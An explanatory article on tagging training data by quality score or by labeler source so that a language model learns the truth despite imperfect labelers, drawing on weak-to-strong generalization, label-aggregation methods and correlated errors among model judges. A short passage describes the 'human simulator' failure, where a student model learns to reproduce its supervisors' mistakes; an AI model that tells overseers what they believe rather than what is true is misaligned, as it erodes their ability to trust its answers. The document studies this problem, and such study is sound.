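# Tagging training data by quality score or by source: which helps a language model learn the truth from imperfect labelers

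## Two ways to tag training data, and the problem they address

A tag is a short piece of text or a special token placed before a training example to describe it. Tags are useful when the examples vary in reliability. A developer can tag each answer, good or bad, train a language model on all of them, and then run the trained model with a chosen tag. A score tag rates the answer, such as "4 out of 5". A source tag names where the answer came from, such as a particular person, model, website or dataset.

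Labelers are the people or models that supply the answers, and the student is the model that learns from them. A student that learns to predict labelers' answers can learn their mistakes as well as their knowledge. Whether a tag helps the student separate the two depends on the kind of mistakes the labelers make and what the tag records.

### Labelers of unequal reliability

Suppose three people split a set of multiple-choice questions equally, with each question going to only one of them. One person is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 10% of the time, so about 37% of the pooled answers are right. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) simulated this pool on five question-answering benchmarks. Real pools can be just as uneven. Among 4,048 crowd workers who judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, agreement with the reference label ranged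 from 0.09 to 1.00.

Developers usually combine labels by majority vote or averaging and discard the record of who gave each one. When each question has a single label, voting is impossible, so the developer pools all the labels and the student model learns the worst labelers' errors. Ghiasvand and colleagues kept the labelers' identities and let the training procedure estimate how far to trust each labeler, without telling it who was reliable. On the simulated benchmarks, this beat ordinary training on the pooled labels by an average of 5.0 percentage points, so a record of who gave each label is useful on its own.

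### A student stronger than its labelers

A modern language model has usually been trained on far more text than its labelers have read before it is trained on their answers. It may use those answers to identify the task, then respond based on what it learned earlier, or it may learn to predict what the labeler would say, mistakes included. Both lower the training loss, but predicting the labeler perfectly lowers it further, because the loss measures distance from the labeler's answers, not from the truth. AI alignment theorists call the second outcome a "human simulator".

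Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a project at OpenAI, gave this problem its standard experimental form. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label fresh questions, and trained a larger model on the small model's labels. For comparison they also trained the larger model on true labels, which sets a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

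PGR = (student's accuracy − labeler's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − labeler's accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its labeler, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

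The students did imitate their labelers. Where the gap between student and labeler was large, accuracy on the true answers often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 points of PGR, but finding that moment requires the true labels. Burns and colleagues also note that with unlimited data, plain training on the labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Surprisingly, larger students copied their labelers' mistakes less often than smaller students did. This may be a peculiarity of the set-up, since nobody had trained these models to predict small models' outputs, whereas a model trained on a great deal of human writing may easily predict human errors.

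Researchers still disagree about why the student outperforms its labeler. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three proposed explanations: the student can represent more than the labeler, its training includes stronger regularization (a penalty that discourages close fitting), or its training stops before it has learned all the labeler's errors.

Methods have advanced since 2023. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent a week on four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with small open models. A group of Claude agents then reached 0.97. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain vanished in production, so the result is weak evidence that anyone has solved the general problem.

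Free-form answers show the same pattern as the classification tasks of 2023. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) trained larger models on database queries, solutions to math problems and replies to instructions written by small models. The larger models beat the small ones on every task but fell well short of the same models trained on true answers. The paper concludes that models trained this way inevitably learn to imitate errors in the data. Training them further on preference comparisons, a common next step, added little or nothing when the comparisons were also unreliable.

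### Quirks and random errors

How much of a labeler's error passes to the student depends heavily on whether the student can predict the error. For example, a labeler who believes that a planet nearer the Sun must be hotter will always say, wrongly, that Mercury is hotter than Venus. This is a quirk, a systematic error that a student could learn to predict from the question or the answer. If another labeler knows that Venus is hotter but clicks the wrong box because the phone rang, that is a random error, which the student can't predict from the question.

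Random and systematic errors have very different effects, even at the same rate. Two labelers might each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right, one erring at random and the other on a recognisable 30% of questions, such as the longest ones. A student that perfectly learns the first labeler's habits will put 70% of its probability on the right answer to every question, so it will score 100% if it always gives the likelier answer. A student that perfectly learns the second labeler's habits will score 70%, because it will get the same questions wrong as the labeler.

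Burns and colleagues tested nearly this contrast with simple classifiers built on a language model's internal features. In one version, the labeler used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly and hardly improved on it. In another, they randomly flipped true labels until the labels were as accurate as that labeler's, and the student did substantially better than its labels. When they added random flips to the first labeler's labels, the student recovered roughly the labeler's accuracy before the flips, because it averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones. In a more extreme test on full language models, they included the labeler's answer in every question, which made imitation trivial, and the average performance gap recovered (PGR) dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002.

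A second effect appears when there are more than two possible answers, because random errors scatter over many wrong answers while quirks concentrate on one. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, corrupted 20% of the labels for a model that sorts messages into named categories. Random replacements lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing each label with the wrong option that models most often confuse with it lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. These are single runs on synthetic data, and the second kind of error, unlike the first, is both consistent and plausible, so the experiment can't show which property caused the larger drop.

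In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in such data puts 50% of its probability on the correct solution, measured against all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced. When the wrong solutions were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) reached 59.0%, a modest advantage that the smaller models did not show. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, it reached 48.8%, and no size of model preferred the truth. The gap between the two kinds of error was wider when the models wrote out their likeliest answer. At the largest size, those trained on random errors solved 52.8%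 of the test problems and those trained on the false rule solved 35.5%. Random errors are spread over many answers, so a single wrong answer is rarely the likeliest. The truth did gain some advantage over one other false rule in the same work.

Krestnikov's work also bears on what "predictable" means. In a further set of experiments the wrong answer came from a fixed list, and what varied was how the training data chose it. When one digit of the problem determined the choice, a 474-million-parameter model could learn the pattern, and the share of the correct answer fell to 43.4%. When the choice depended on a sum over all the numbers in the problem, the model never learned it, and the share was 54.8%, practically the same as for random errors. Both patterns were fully deterministic. So the same mistake can be a quirk for one student and a random error for another, and a more capable student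 may turn some of the second into the first. (The lower share could also reflect less confidence in the arithmetic, which the experiment did not rule out, and the correct answer still outweighed the particular wrong one that the data used.)

Real labelers make both kinds of error, but Ye and colleagues expect the errors of small models and hurried people on complex tasks to be mostly systematic, because they come from failures of reasoning or from social biases. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traces the distinction between the two kinds to a 1979 statistical method by Dawid and Skene, which estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together.

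A labeler's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the labeler's value. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for linear student models, with error measured as squared error. They construct two cases in which the labelers have the same average error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better when it cannot represent the largest part of the labelers' error, because it then filters that part out. Large language models are not linear, so these numbers do not apply to them, but the experiments above suggest the same conclusion.

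### Training with a tag

One way to handle unreliable labels is to remove them. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a small network uses the weak model's internal activations to estimate whether each of that model's labels is correct, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest estimates. But a labeler with one false belief about planets may be excellent on chemistry. Tagging keeps the whole dataset, so the student can still learn from answers that removal would discard.

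Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model so as to maximise log p(answer | question), averaged over the training examples. Conditional training puts the tag among the things that the model sees before the answer:

maximise the average of log p(answer | question, tag)

In the simplest version, the tag is the only change. The student learns a separate distribution of answers for each tag value, whereas a student trained without tags learns a single blend. At test time, the user attaches a tag value, called the test-time setting, to each new question, and the student answers from the matching distribution.

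The table shows one wrong answer written as a training example in each form. The answer comes from labeler B, who holds the belief about distance from the Sun.

| Form | Text before the answer | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untagged | Which planet is hotter, Mercury or Venus? | Mercury |
| With a score tag | Rating: 1 out of 5. Which planet is hotter, Mercury or Venus? | Mercury |
| With a source tag | Labeler: B. Which planet is hotter, Mercury or Venus? | Mercury |

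The untagged example trains the student to answer Mercury in all circumstances. The score tag ties that answer to a rating of 1, so a user who later asks for a rating of 5 should be less likely to get it. This works only if the scorer, the person or model that gave the rating, knew that the right answer was Venus. A scorer who shared B's belief would have written "5 out of 5", and asking for the top rating would then lead to the wrong planet. The source tag doesn't require anyone to judge the answer. B's answers are tagged with B's name whether they are right or wrong, so B's belief affects only what the student says under B's name, as long as the student does not carry it over to other names. However, the source tag doesn't show whether B was right.

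Anyone with such data therefore needs to find out which tag better separates the truth from the quirks of labelers and scorers, and which tag a user can set sensibly at test time. For a score, the obvious setting is the top of the scale, although that means asking for what the scorer liked. Sources have no equivalent setting, so the user has to know whom to trust on this kind of question, and the dataset may not include anyone trustworthy.

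More data of the same kind may not provide that knowledge. Li and Cai describe two situations that look identical to someone who sees only the questions and the labelers' answers, no matter how many they see. Training the best student requires weighting the first labeler 5/8 and the second 3/8 in one situation, and the reverse in the other. Their proof concerns weights in training and again assumes a linear student, but a user choosing between two source tags lacks the same information. In their setting, a limited number of questions with known true answers is enough to tell the two situations apart.

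## Deciding what the tag records: what each kind can separate

A developer can work out, before training anything, what an ideal student with plenty of data would learn from each kind of tag. The probability that this student assigns to an answer equals that answer's share of the examples with the same question and tag, so the calculation depends only on who gave which answers and who rated them. Real questions seldom repeat, so an actual student has to generalise from similar ones.

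### What a student learns from a score tag

Call the question x, the answer y and the score s. By Bayes' rule, the student learns

p(y | x, s) = p(y | x) × p(s | x, y) / p(s | x)

In Bayes' rule, the denominator p(s | x) is the same for every answer to a given question, so p(y | x, s) is proportional to p(y | x) × p(s | x, y). The first term is how often the labelers as a group give answer y to question x, and the second is how often the scorer gives that answer the score s. Neither term includes the truth, so it affects the result only if some labelers know it or the scorer can detect it.

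For a yes-or-no question, the same rule is easier to follow in odds:

odds of the right answer at a high score = odds in the pool × (chance that a right answer scores high / chance that a wrong answer scores high)

If the scorer gives a high score to 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, asking the model for a high-scoring answer triples the odds of the right answer. If a misconception about the question leads the scorer to give high scores to wrong answers more often than to right ones, asking for a high score makes the right answer less likely than it would be with no tag. A score can only reweight answers that somebody gave, so if every labeler gets a question wrong, the odds of the right answer stay at zero.

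Language models that act as scorers do pass on their own mistakes in this way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) marked 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions against a judge model's answers instead of the official key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third for random choice. This is a harsh test because the judge saw no reasoning, and a scorer that reads a worked solution may notice a mistake it would have made itself.

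Scores for longer answers usually vary by degree, and a simple model shows what a high score buys. Suppose that

s = quality + quirk + noise

where the quirk is anything that the scorer consistently rewards apart from quality, such as length or a confident tone. Let the three parts be independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.5. The total variance is 2.5. When the user asks for a particular score, the expected amount of each part is its share of the variance times the score:

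expected quality = (1 / 2.5) × s = 0.4 × s

Asking for s = 3 therefore yields 1.2 units of quality, 1.2 units of quirk and 0.6 units of noise. This is still better than no tag, which yields an average of zero quality, but every unit of quality comes with a unit of quirk. Asking for s = 5 yields 2 units of each, so a more ambitious setting doesn't improve the ratio. (The constant ratio depends on the normal distributions. If extreme quirks were much more common than extreme quality, a very high score would mostly indicate the quirk.)

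The developer can improve the score itself by averaging ratings. Averaging many ratings of each answer from the same scorer removes the noise, so s = 3 yields 1.5 units of quality and 1.5 of quirk. The quirk remains because the scorer repeats it every time. Averaging over ten scorers with unrelated quirks would cut the variance of the quirk from 1 to 0.1, so each unit of quality would come with only a tenth of a unit of quirk. If all ten scorers liked long answers, averaging would not reduce that shared quirk.

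### What a student learns from a source tag

With a source tag, the student learns p(y | x, k), the distribution of answers that labeler k gives to question x. This distribution doesn't depend on a scorer or on the other labelers. The student reproduces k's quirks, but k's random errors disappear if the student always gives the most likely answer, as they did for the labeler who erred at random on 30% of questions.

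If the student samples, picking each answer as often as its probability suggests, the random errors remain and it is wrong as often as k. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that when labelers are equally likely to answer any question, an idealised student that samples from their blended answers never beats the best of them. If the student instead answers at low temperature, which concentrates probability on the likeliest answers, it in effect takes a majority vote and can beat the best labeler. This can happen even with only one labeler, if that labeler's errors are purely random.

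Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess by training small language models on records of human games, excluding players above a chosen rating, and varying the temperature. At a temperature near zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. They found that the method needs diverse data, so that players' mistakes differ enough to cancel out. Chess players have quirks too, so a vote can evidently remove a large part of real players' errors, though how much varies with the pool.

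A single model can also learn to distinguish two sources. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the question contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another task, he judges whether two sentences contradict each other by looking for words such as "not" and "never". All 96 models, which covered twelve datasets and eight base models, learned to answer differently depending on the name.

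Even when Bob's name was in the context, the models still represented the right answer internally. A simple classifier, trained on a model's internal activations in Alice's contexts and applied in Bob's, recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts (measured by how well it ranked true statements above false ones). The experiment shows that a model can keep a truthful source separate from a quirky one. However, Alice was always right by construction, and a developer with ordinary data has no such source.

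### A worked example with 100 questions

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no questions, 20 are about popular misconceptions. Labeler A believes all the misconceptions and gets those 20 questions wrong, but answers the other 80 correctly. Labeler B has no false beliefs but makes random careless errors, and is right 75% of the time on both kinds of question. Each labeler supplies half of the training answers to each kind.

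Without tags, the student learns a mix of A's and B's answers. The probability of the right answer is (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875 on an ordinary question and (0 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.375 on a misconception, where the popular wrong answer is more likely. A student that gives the most likely answer therefore gets 80 of the 100 questions right. With tag A it also gets 80, because it reproduces A's answers. With tag B the right answer has a probability of 0.75 on every question, so the student gets all 100 right.

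With score tags, the result depends on the scorer. A scorer who shares A's beliefs gives high scores to right answers on ordinary questions and to wrong answers on misconceptions, so a student set to a high score gets 80 of the 100 questions right. A student set to a low score would get the 20 misconceptions right and everything else wrong. A separate scorer might instead judge each answer correctly 75% of the time, with random errors. On a misconception, the odds of the right answer in the pool are 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. A high score from this scorer triples them to 1.8, a probability of 0.643, so the student gives the right answer to all 100 questions.

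| Tag setting | Probability of the right answer, 80 ordinary questions | Probability of the right answer, 20 misconceptions | Right answers if the student gives the likeliest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tag | 0.875 | 0.375 | 80 |
| Source A | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Source B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100 |
| High score, scorer shares A's beliefs | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| High score, separate scorer with random errors | 0.955 | 0.643 | 100 |
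| Source B and high score, scorer shares A's beliefs | 1 | 0 | 80 |

A source tag keeps the student from learning the quirks of any labeler except the one it names. A score tag can also filter out labelers' quirks, but the student then picks up the scorer's. Using both tags isn't automatically safer, as the last row of the table shows. B's answers to the misconceptions are mostly right, but this scorer gives high scores only to B's slips, so adding the score tag to the source tag selects B's wrong answers.

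Tag B gives the better student even though labeler A is more accurate overall, at 80% against labeler B's 75%, so a user who chose between the tags by overall accuracy would choose the wrong one.

Of the two successful settings, only the high score depends on how much of the data A supplies. If A supplied three quarters of the answers instead of half, the probability of the right answer to a misconception would fall to 0.1875 without tags. The separate scorer would still triple the odds, but that would raise the probability only to 0.409, so the student set to a high score would drop back to 80. A scorer with random errors would have to be right more than 81% of the time, instead of more than 62.5%. Tag B would still give 100, because A's answers don't affect what the student learns under that tag. If A supplied less than a third of the answers, the student would get all 100 without any tags.

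The score tag would do better with a different pair of labelers. Suppose A is wrong about 20 astronomy questions, a labeler C is wrong about 20 chemistry questions, and both are right about everything else. Each source tag gives 80 correct answers, because the student repeats that labeler's 20 errors. On the 40 disputed questions, the right answer makes up half of the pool, so the scorer with random errors raises that share to 0.75 and the student gets all 100 questions right. To match that with source tags, the user would have to choose C's tag for astronomy questions and A's for chemistry.

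Sometimes labelers do part of this sorting themselves by answering only what they know. For two labelers, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give a condition that a student must meet to beat both of them by reproducing their blended answers. Averaged over the test questions, this product must be positive:

(A's expected reward − B's expected reward) × (A's share of the answers − B's share)

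In other words, each labeler must tend to answer more of the questions where they are the better labeler. In the 100-question example, the two shares are always equal, so the product is zero and a student that samples from the blend cannot beat both labelers. It gets 77.5 on average, halfway between A's 80 and B's 75. This is a reason to use a tag when labelers could not choose what to answer, as in most paid labeling.

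### What the example assumes

The score of 100 under tag B depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the student can represent the truth about all 100 questions. If it doesn't represent which planets are hot, seeing "Venus" three times out of four won't teach it the answer to a new question about a different pair of planets. The second is that it treats B's errors as noise and doesn't memorise them. A student that trains on the same answers many times may learn B's individual errors, which will make its answers to similar new questions less reliable.

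B's errors must also look random to this student. A careless labeler may make more mistakes on long questions or late in the day, and a capable student could learn either pattern if it shows in the data. Learning the pattern does little harm by itself, as long as B is still right more often than wrong on every kind of question. If B were right on 45% of misconceptions and 82.5% of the rest, B's overall accuracy would still be 75%, but the student would get only 80%.

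Abreu and colleagues show how much a student can gain when these assumptions hold. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of them. Each expert was wrong about the rest, and the experts made their errors independently. The researchers then trained a small language model (GPT-2) on the experts' writing. The model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it gave its most likely answer, but only close to 20% when it sampled its answers. Abreu and colleagues add that in reality people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it.

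The example also assumes that A's beliefs don't affect the student's answers under tag B. The same weights produce the answers under every tag, so some of what the student learns from A's examples may carry over. Mallen and colleagues suspect this happens even in their own models, which they trained specifically to distinguish two names.

### What labelers' identities reveal

In the 100-question example, the reader knows that B is careless and A is misinformed, but a developer usually doesn't know this about their labelers. If the developer has kept the labelers' identities, and the labelers have answered some of the same questions, the developer can estimate how accurate each one is from the pattern of agreement between them, without any verified answers.

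Take three labelers who answer yes-or-no questions. Write yes as +1 and no as −1, for both their labels and the truth. If a labeler is right with probability p, the average of label × truth is a = 2p − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right and 0 for someone who guesses. The truth is unknown, so nobody can calculate a directly. What the developer can calculate is m12, the average of labeler 1's label times labeler 2's label. This equals the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Since truth × truth is always 1, it makes no difference to multiply each label by the truth first:

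m12 = average of (label 1 × truth) × (label 2 × truth) = a1 × a2

The last step holds only if the two labelers' errors are independent given the truth, so that one labeler's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. In the same way, m13 = a1 × a3 and m23 = a2 × a3. Multiplying m12 by m13 and dividing by m23 cancels a2 and a3, which leaves

a1 = √(m12 × m13 / m23)

Suppose that labelers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then m12 = 0.48, m13 = 0.32 and m23 = 0.24. The formula gives a1 = √0.64 = 0.8, so labeler 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for labeler 2 and 70% for labeler 3.

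*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) builds a labeling system on these equations. With more than three labelers, it solves the equations for many groups of three and takes the mean or median of the answers. The equations give how far each labeler's accuracy is from 50%, but not in which direction, because three labelers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with one another exactly as often as those above. The paper settles the direction by assuming that labelers are better than chance on average. The simple formula also requires each labeler to be equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) extends the method to labelers who are not, if the developer knows how common each true answer is.

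The idea is much older than language models. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes when nobody knows the patient's true response. According to the documentation of Stan, a statistical programming language, they applied their model to the coding of what doctors say about patient histories. The model gives each labeler a table of error rates, which lists the probability of every possible response for every possible true answer. So it can represent a doctor who often mistakes one condition for another but rarely the reverse. Like the three-labeler calculation, it assumes that responses are independent given the truth:

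p(all responses | truth) = p(response 1 | truth) × p(response 2 | truth) × …

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that this makes it a "naive Bayes" model, and that anyone who knew the error rates and how common each answer is could calculate the most probable true answer to every question. These are unknown at the start, so the method estimates them together with the true answers. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, describe the procedure for yes-or-no questions such as whether a lesion is malignant. It takes the majority vote as a first estimate of the true answers. It then calculates each labeler's error rates as if that estimate were correct, uses them to recalculate the probability of each true answer, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. Each round fits the data better, but the final result may not be the best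 possible, so they suggest trying several starting points.

The outcome is a weighted vote in which reliable labelers count for more. Suppose three labelers have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and the best one says yes while the other two say no. If yes and no are equally likely before anyone labels, the odds of yes to no are (0.9 / 0.1) to (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.7 / 0.3), or 9 to 9.33, so no is slightly more probable. Two weaker labelers who agree can therefore outweigh a better one, but only under the model's assumption that labelers err independently.

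A developer can use these estimates to help decide which source tag to trust, or can turn them into a score tag by marking each answer with the probability that it is right. The source can't be recovered from the score, so it makes sense to keep a record of who gave each answer even if the tag will be a score. The classic methods need several labels per question, but Ghiasvand and colleagues' method estimates reliability from one label per question.

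### When labelers share errors

When labelers share beliefs, the assumption of independence fails and the estimates can be badly wrong. If a new labeler, D, has exactly the same beliefs as A, the two agree on every question. Each of them agrees with B on 65% of questions: 60 of the 80 ordinary ones, where B is right, and 5 of the 20 misconceptions, where B is wrong. The averages are therefore 1 for A and D and 0.3 for the pairs that include B. The three-labeler formula puts A and D at 100% accuracy and B at 65%, when the true figures are 80%, 80% and 75%. Dawid and Skene's model would fail in the same way. Independent labelers would produce exactly these agreement rates if A's answers were the truth, so the rates contain no sign of a mistake. A developer who computed scores from these estimates would give every popular misconception a perfect rating.

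The same thing happens when a developer trusts one senior labeler and checks the rest against that person. Walter and Irwig warn against this in medical research because treating a senior clinician as error-free biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Here, checking B against A would again put B's accuracy at 65%, ten points too low.

Raykar and colleagues admit in footnotes that their assumptions are not strictly true. Some radiologists are better at particular kinds of lesion, and almost all of them agree about an advanced cancer because it is easy to see. One response, in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024), is to add terms for how difficult each question is and how easily a labeler could guess it. This should help when labelers make mistakes together only because some questions are hard. It is less obvious that it would help with misconceptions,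 where labelers agree with one another and none seems to find the question difficult.

Knowing each labeler's true accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a case with three labelers in which a method that assumes independence gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1, even with the correct accuracy for each labeler. They also prove that the problem can persist no matter how many labelers are added, even if all of them are better than chance. With some fixed probability, the whole group shifts toward the wrong answer together, and a method that assumes independence treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. A method that models the dependence can avoid such errors, and theirs outperformed the classic methods on three real tasks with language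 models as labelers.

Several recent measurements show how strong this dependence is among language models, which now do much of the labeling and scoring. A standard way to express it is as the number of independent labelers that would carry the same information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between errors)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges built from five small open models, each prompted in two ways. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. These were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often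 as independent judges would. Using better models, or models from different companies, therefore doesn't guarantee more independent errors.

Adding the small models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong models make different mistakes. But a majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies on their own. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes judges share, then choosing a voting method accordingly. On eight further datasets, their procedure selected a plain majority vote every time, so the case for more elaborate voting on ordinary data remains weak.

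Kohli (2026) tested the classic remedies in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, and together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right roughly 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent judges, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. Differences in difficulty between questions explained only 7% of the gap in the main analysis. The "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that people often dispute, so some of the models' shared errors may be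 reasonable disagreements.

Neither tag can correct an error that every labeler makes. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a smaller share in a legal benchmark, with all 15 models wrong on 1.6% of questions. Source tags can't help on these questions because no labeler gave the right answer. A scorer that makes the same error would rate the wrong answer highly, and even a perfect scorer would have no right answer to reward. The student might still have learned the right answer in earlier training, but neither tag would direct it there. On the other 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but it is hard to identify. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average,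 and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

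## Writing a score tag: control tokens and attribute ratings

To write score tags, a developer chooses a scorer, has it rate every answer or every sentence, turns each rating into a short tag and trains the student on the tagged text. Of two methods from 2023, one marks every sentence as good or bad, while the other puts a line of ratings such as "quality:6, toxicity:0, humor:9" before every answer.

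### Marking sentences as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small language models from scratch on text that an automatic scorer had marked. The marks were control tokens, which are new symbols in the model's vocabulary that ordinary text never contains. If R is the score of a sentence or line and t is a threshold, the rule is

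tag = good if R ≥ t, otherwise bad

They tried this on three tasks, each with its own scorer. For toxicity they used Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is rude or disrespectful. For personal information they used Scrubadub, which searches for email addresses, phone numbers and similar patterns, as well as the names of people, places and organizations. For code style they used pycodestyle, which counts violations of Python's official style guide. On the last two tasks they set the threshold at zero, so text with even one violation got the bad token.

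The student learned to predict the tokens as well as the text:

maximise log p(tag 1, sentence 1, tag 2, sentence 2, …)

A student trained this way can write the bad token itself in the middle of a passage and then continue with the kind of text it marks. Korbak and colleagues therefore started each sample with the good token and set the probability of the bad one to zero. They also left a random 1% of training sentences without a token, which slightly improved the models' predictions of ordinary text.

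They compared conditional training with four other ways to use the same scores and with ordinary pretraining, which ignores the scores. The table also gives each model's average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after fine-tuning on each task.

| Objective | What it does with low-scoring text | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pretraining | Treats it like any other text | 72.1 | 72.1 |
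| Conditional training | Keeps it, after a bad token | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Lowers the probability of its words | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight, relative to the score that the model expected | 66.0 | 72.7 |

On toxicity, the average score of the models' own text fell by a factor of about 13, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training. Only conditional training gave one of the best trade-offs between score and general capability on all three tasks. Capability here means how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, or of a related model for code. Filtering scored better on code style but lost more capability there and on personal information. On HumanEval, which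 tests whether generated code solves a problem, conditional training did worse than ordinary pretraining and no better than filtering.

Tagging from the start worked better than tagging late. On personal information, where lower scores are better, conditional training throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for ordinary pretraining that switched to conditional training halfway through the data. Models trained with tags throughout were also more robust to prompts that another language model wrote to provoke bad output, although the attacks were still getting stronger after ten rounds.

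These models had 124 million parameters, tiny by present standards, and the results provide little evidence about learning the truth. Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods first among the things that language models should not imitate, but none of their three tasks tests for them. An insult or a badly formatted line is usually recognizable from the text alone, but a false claim such as "Mercury is hotter than Venus" looks like any other sentence about planets.

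The same scorers marked the training data and graded the students. If Detoxify systematically misses politely worded insults, those insults get the good token in training and a clean grade in the evaluation. The large drop in measured toxicity therefore shows that the student learned the scorer's distinction, whether or not the scorer was right. Scrubadub could give a sentence the bad token for naming any person or city. A student conditioned on the good token might then avoid names, which many true answers need.

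### SteerLM's four steps

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, moved the tag to fine-tuning and made it a list of ratings. They used Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. They kept seven of its attributes (quality, helpfulness, creativity, humor, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness) and converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9.

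1. They trained a language model to read a question and an answer and write out the string of ratings. This attribute prediction model is the scorer.
2. The scorer rated all the training data. This covered the Open Assistant answers, which already had human ratings, and about 349,000 conversations from another dataset that had none.
3. They fine-tuned a second model to write the answer given the question and the ratings. This is conditional training with a longer tag.
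4. As an optional last step, they asked this model for answers of quality 9, had the scorer rate what came out, and trained the model again on those answers. Each answer carried the ratings it had received, even where these differed from the ones requested.

To measure what each part contributed, they had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 questions and expressed the total score as a percentage of ChatGPT 3.5's. Plain fine-tuning on Open Assistant reached 79.7%. Adding the human ratings as tags, with no other change, raised the score to 96.2%, by far the largest gain. Further training on the 3,400 answers with the highest human ratings raised it to 98.1%, and replacing the human ratings with the scorer's raised it to 102.7%. The extra dataset and the optional last step added only 1.0 and 0.5 points.

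A scorer trained on human ratings can produce better tags than the ratings themselves. Dong and colleagues explain that some volunteers misread the instructions and some were stricter than others, and that the scorer evens out these differences. The scorer would still reproduce a preference that most of the volunteers shared.

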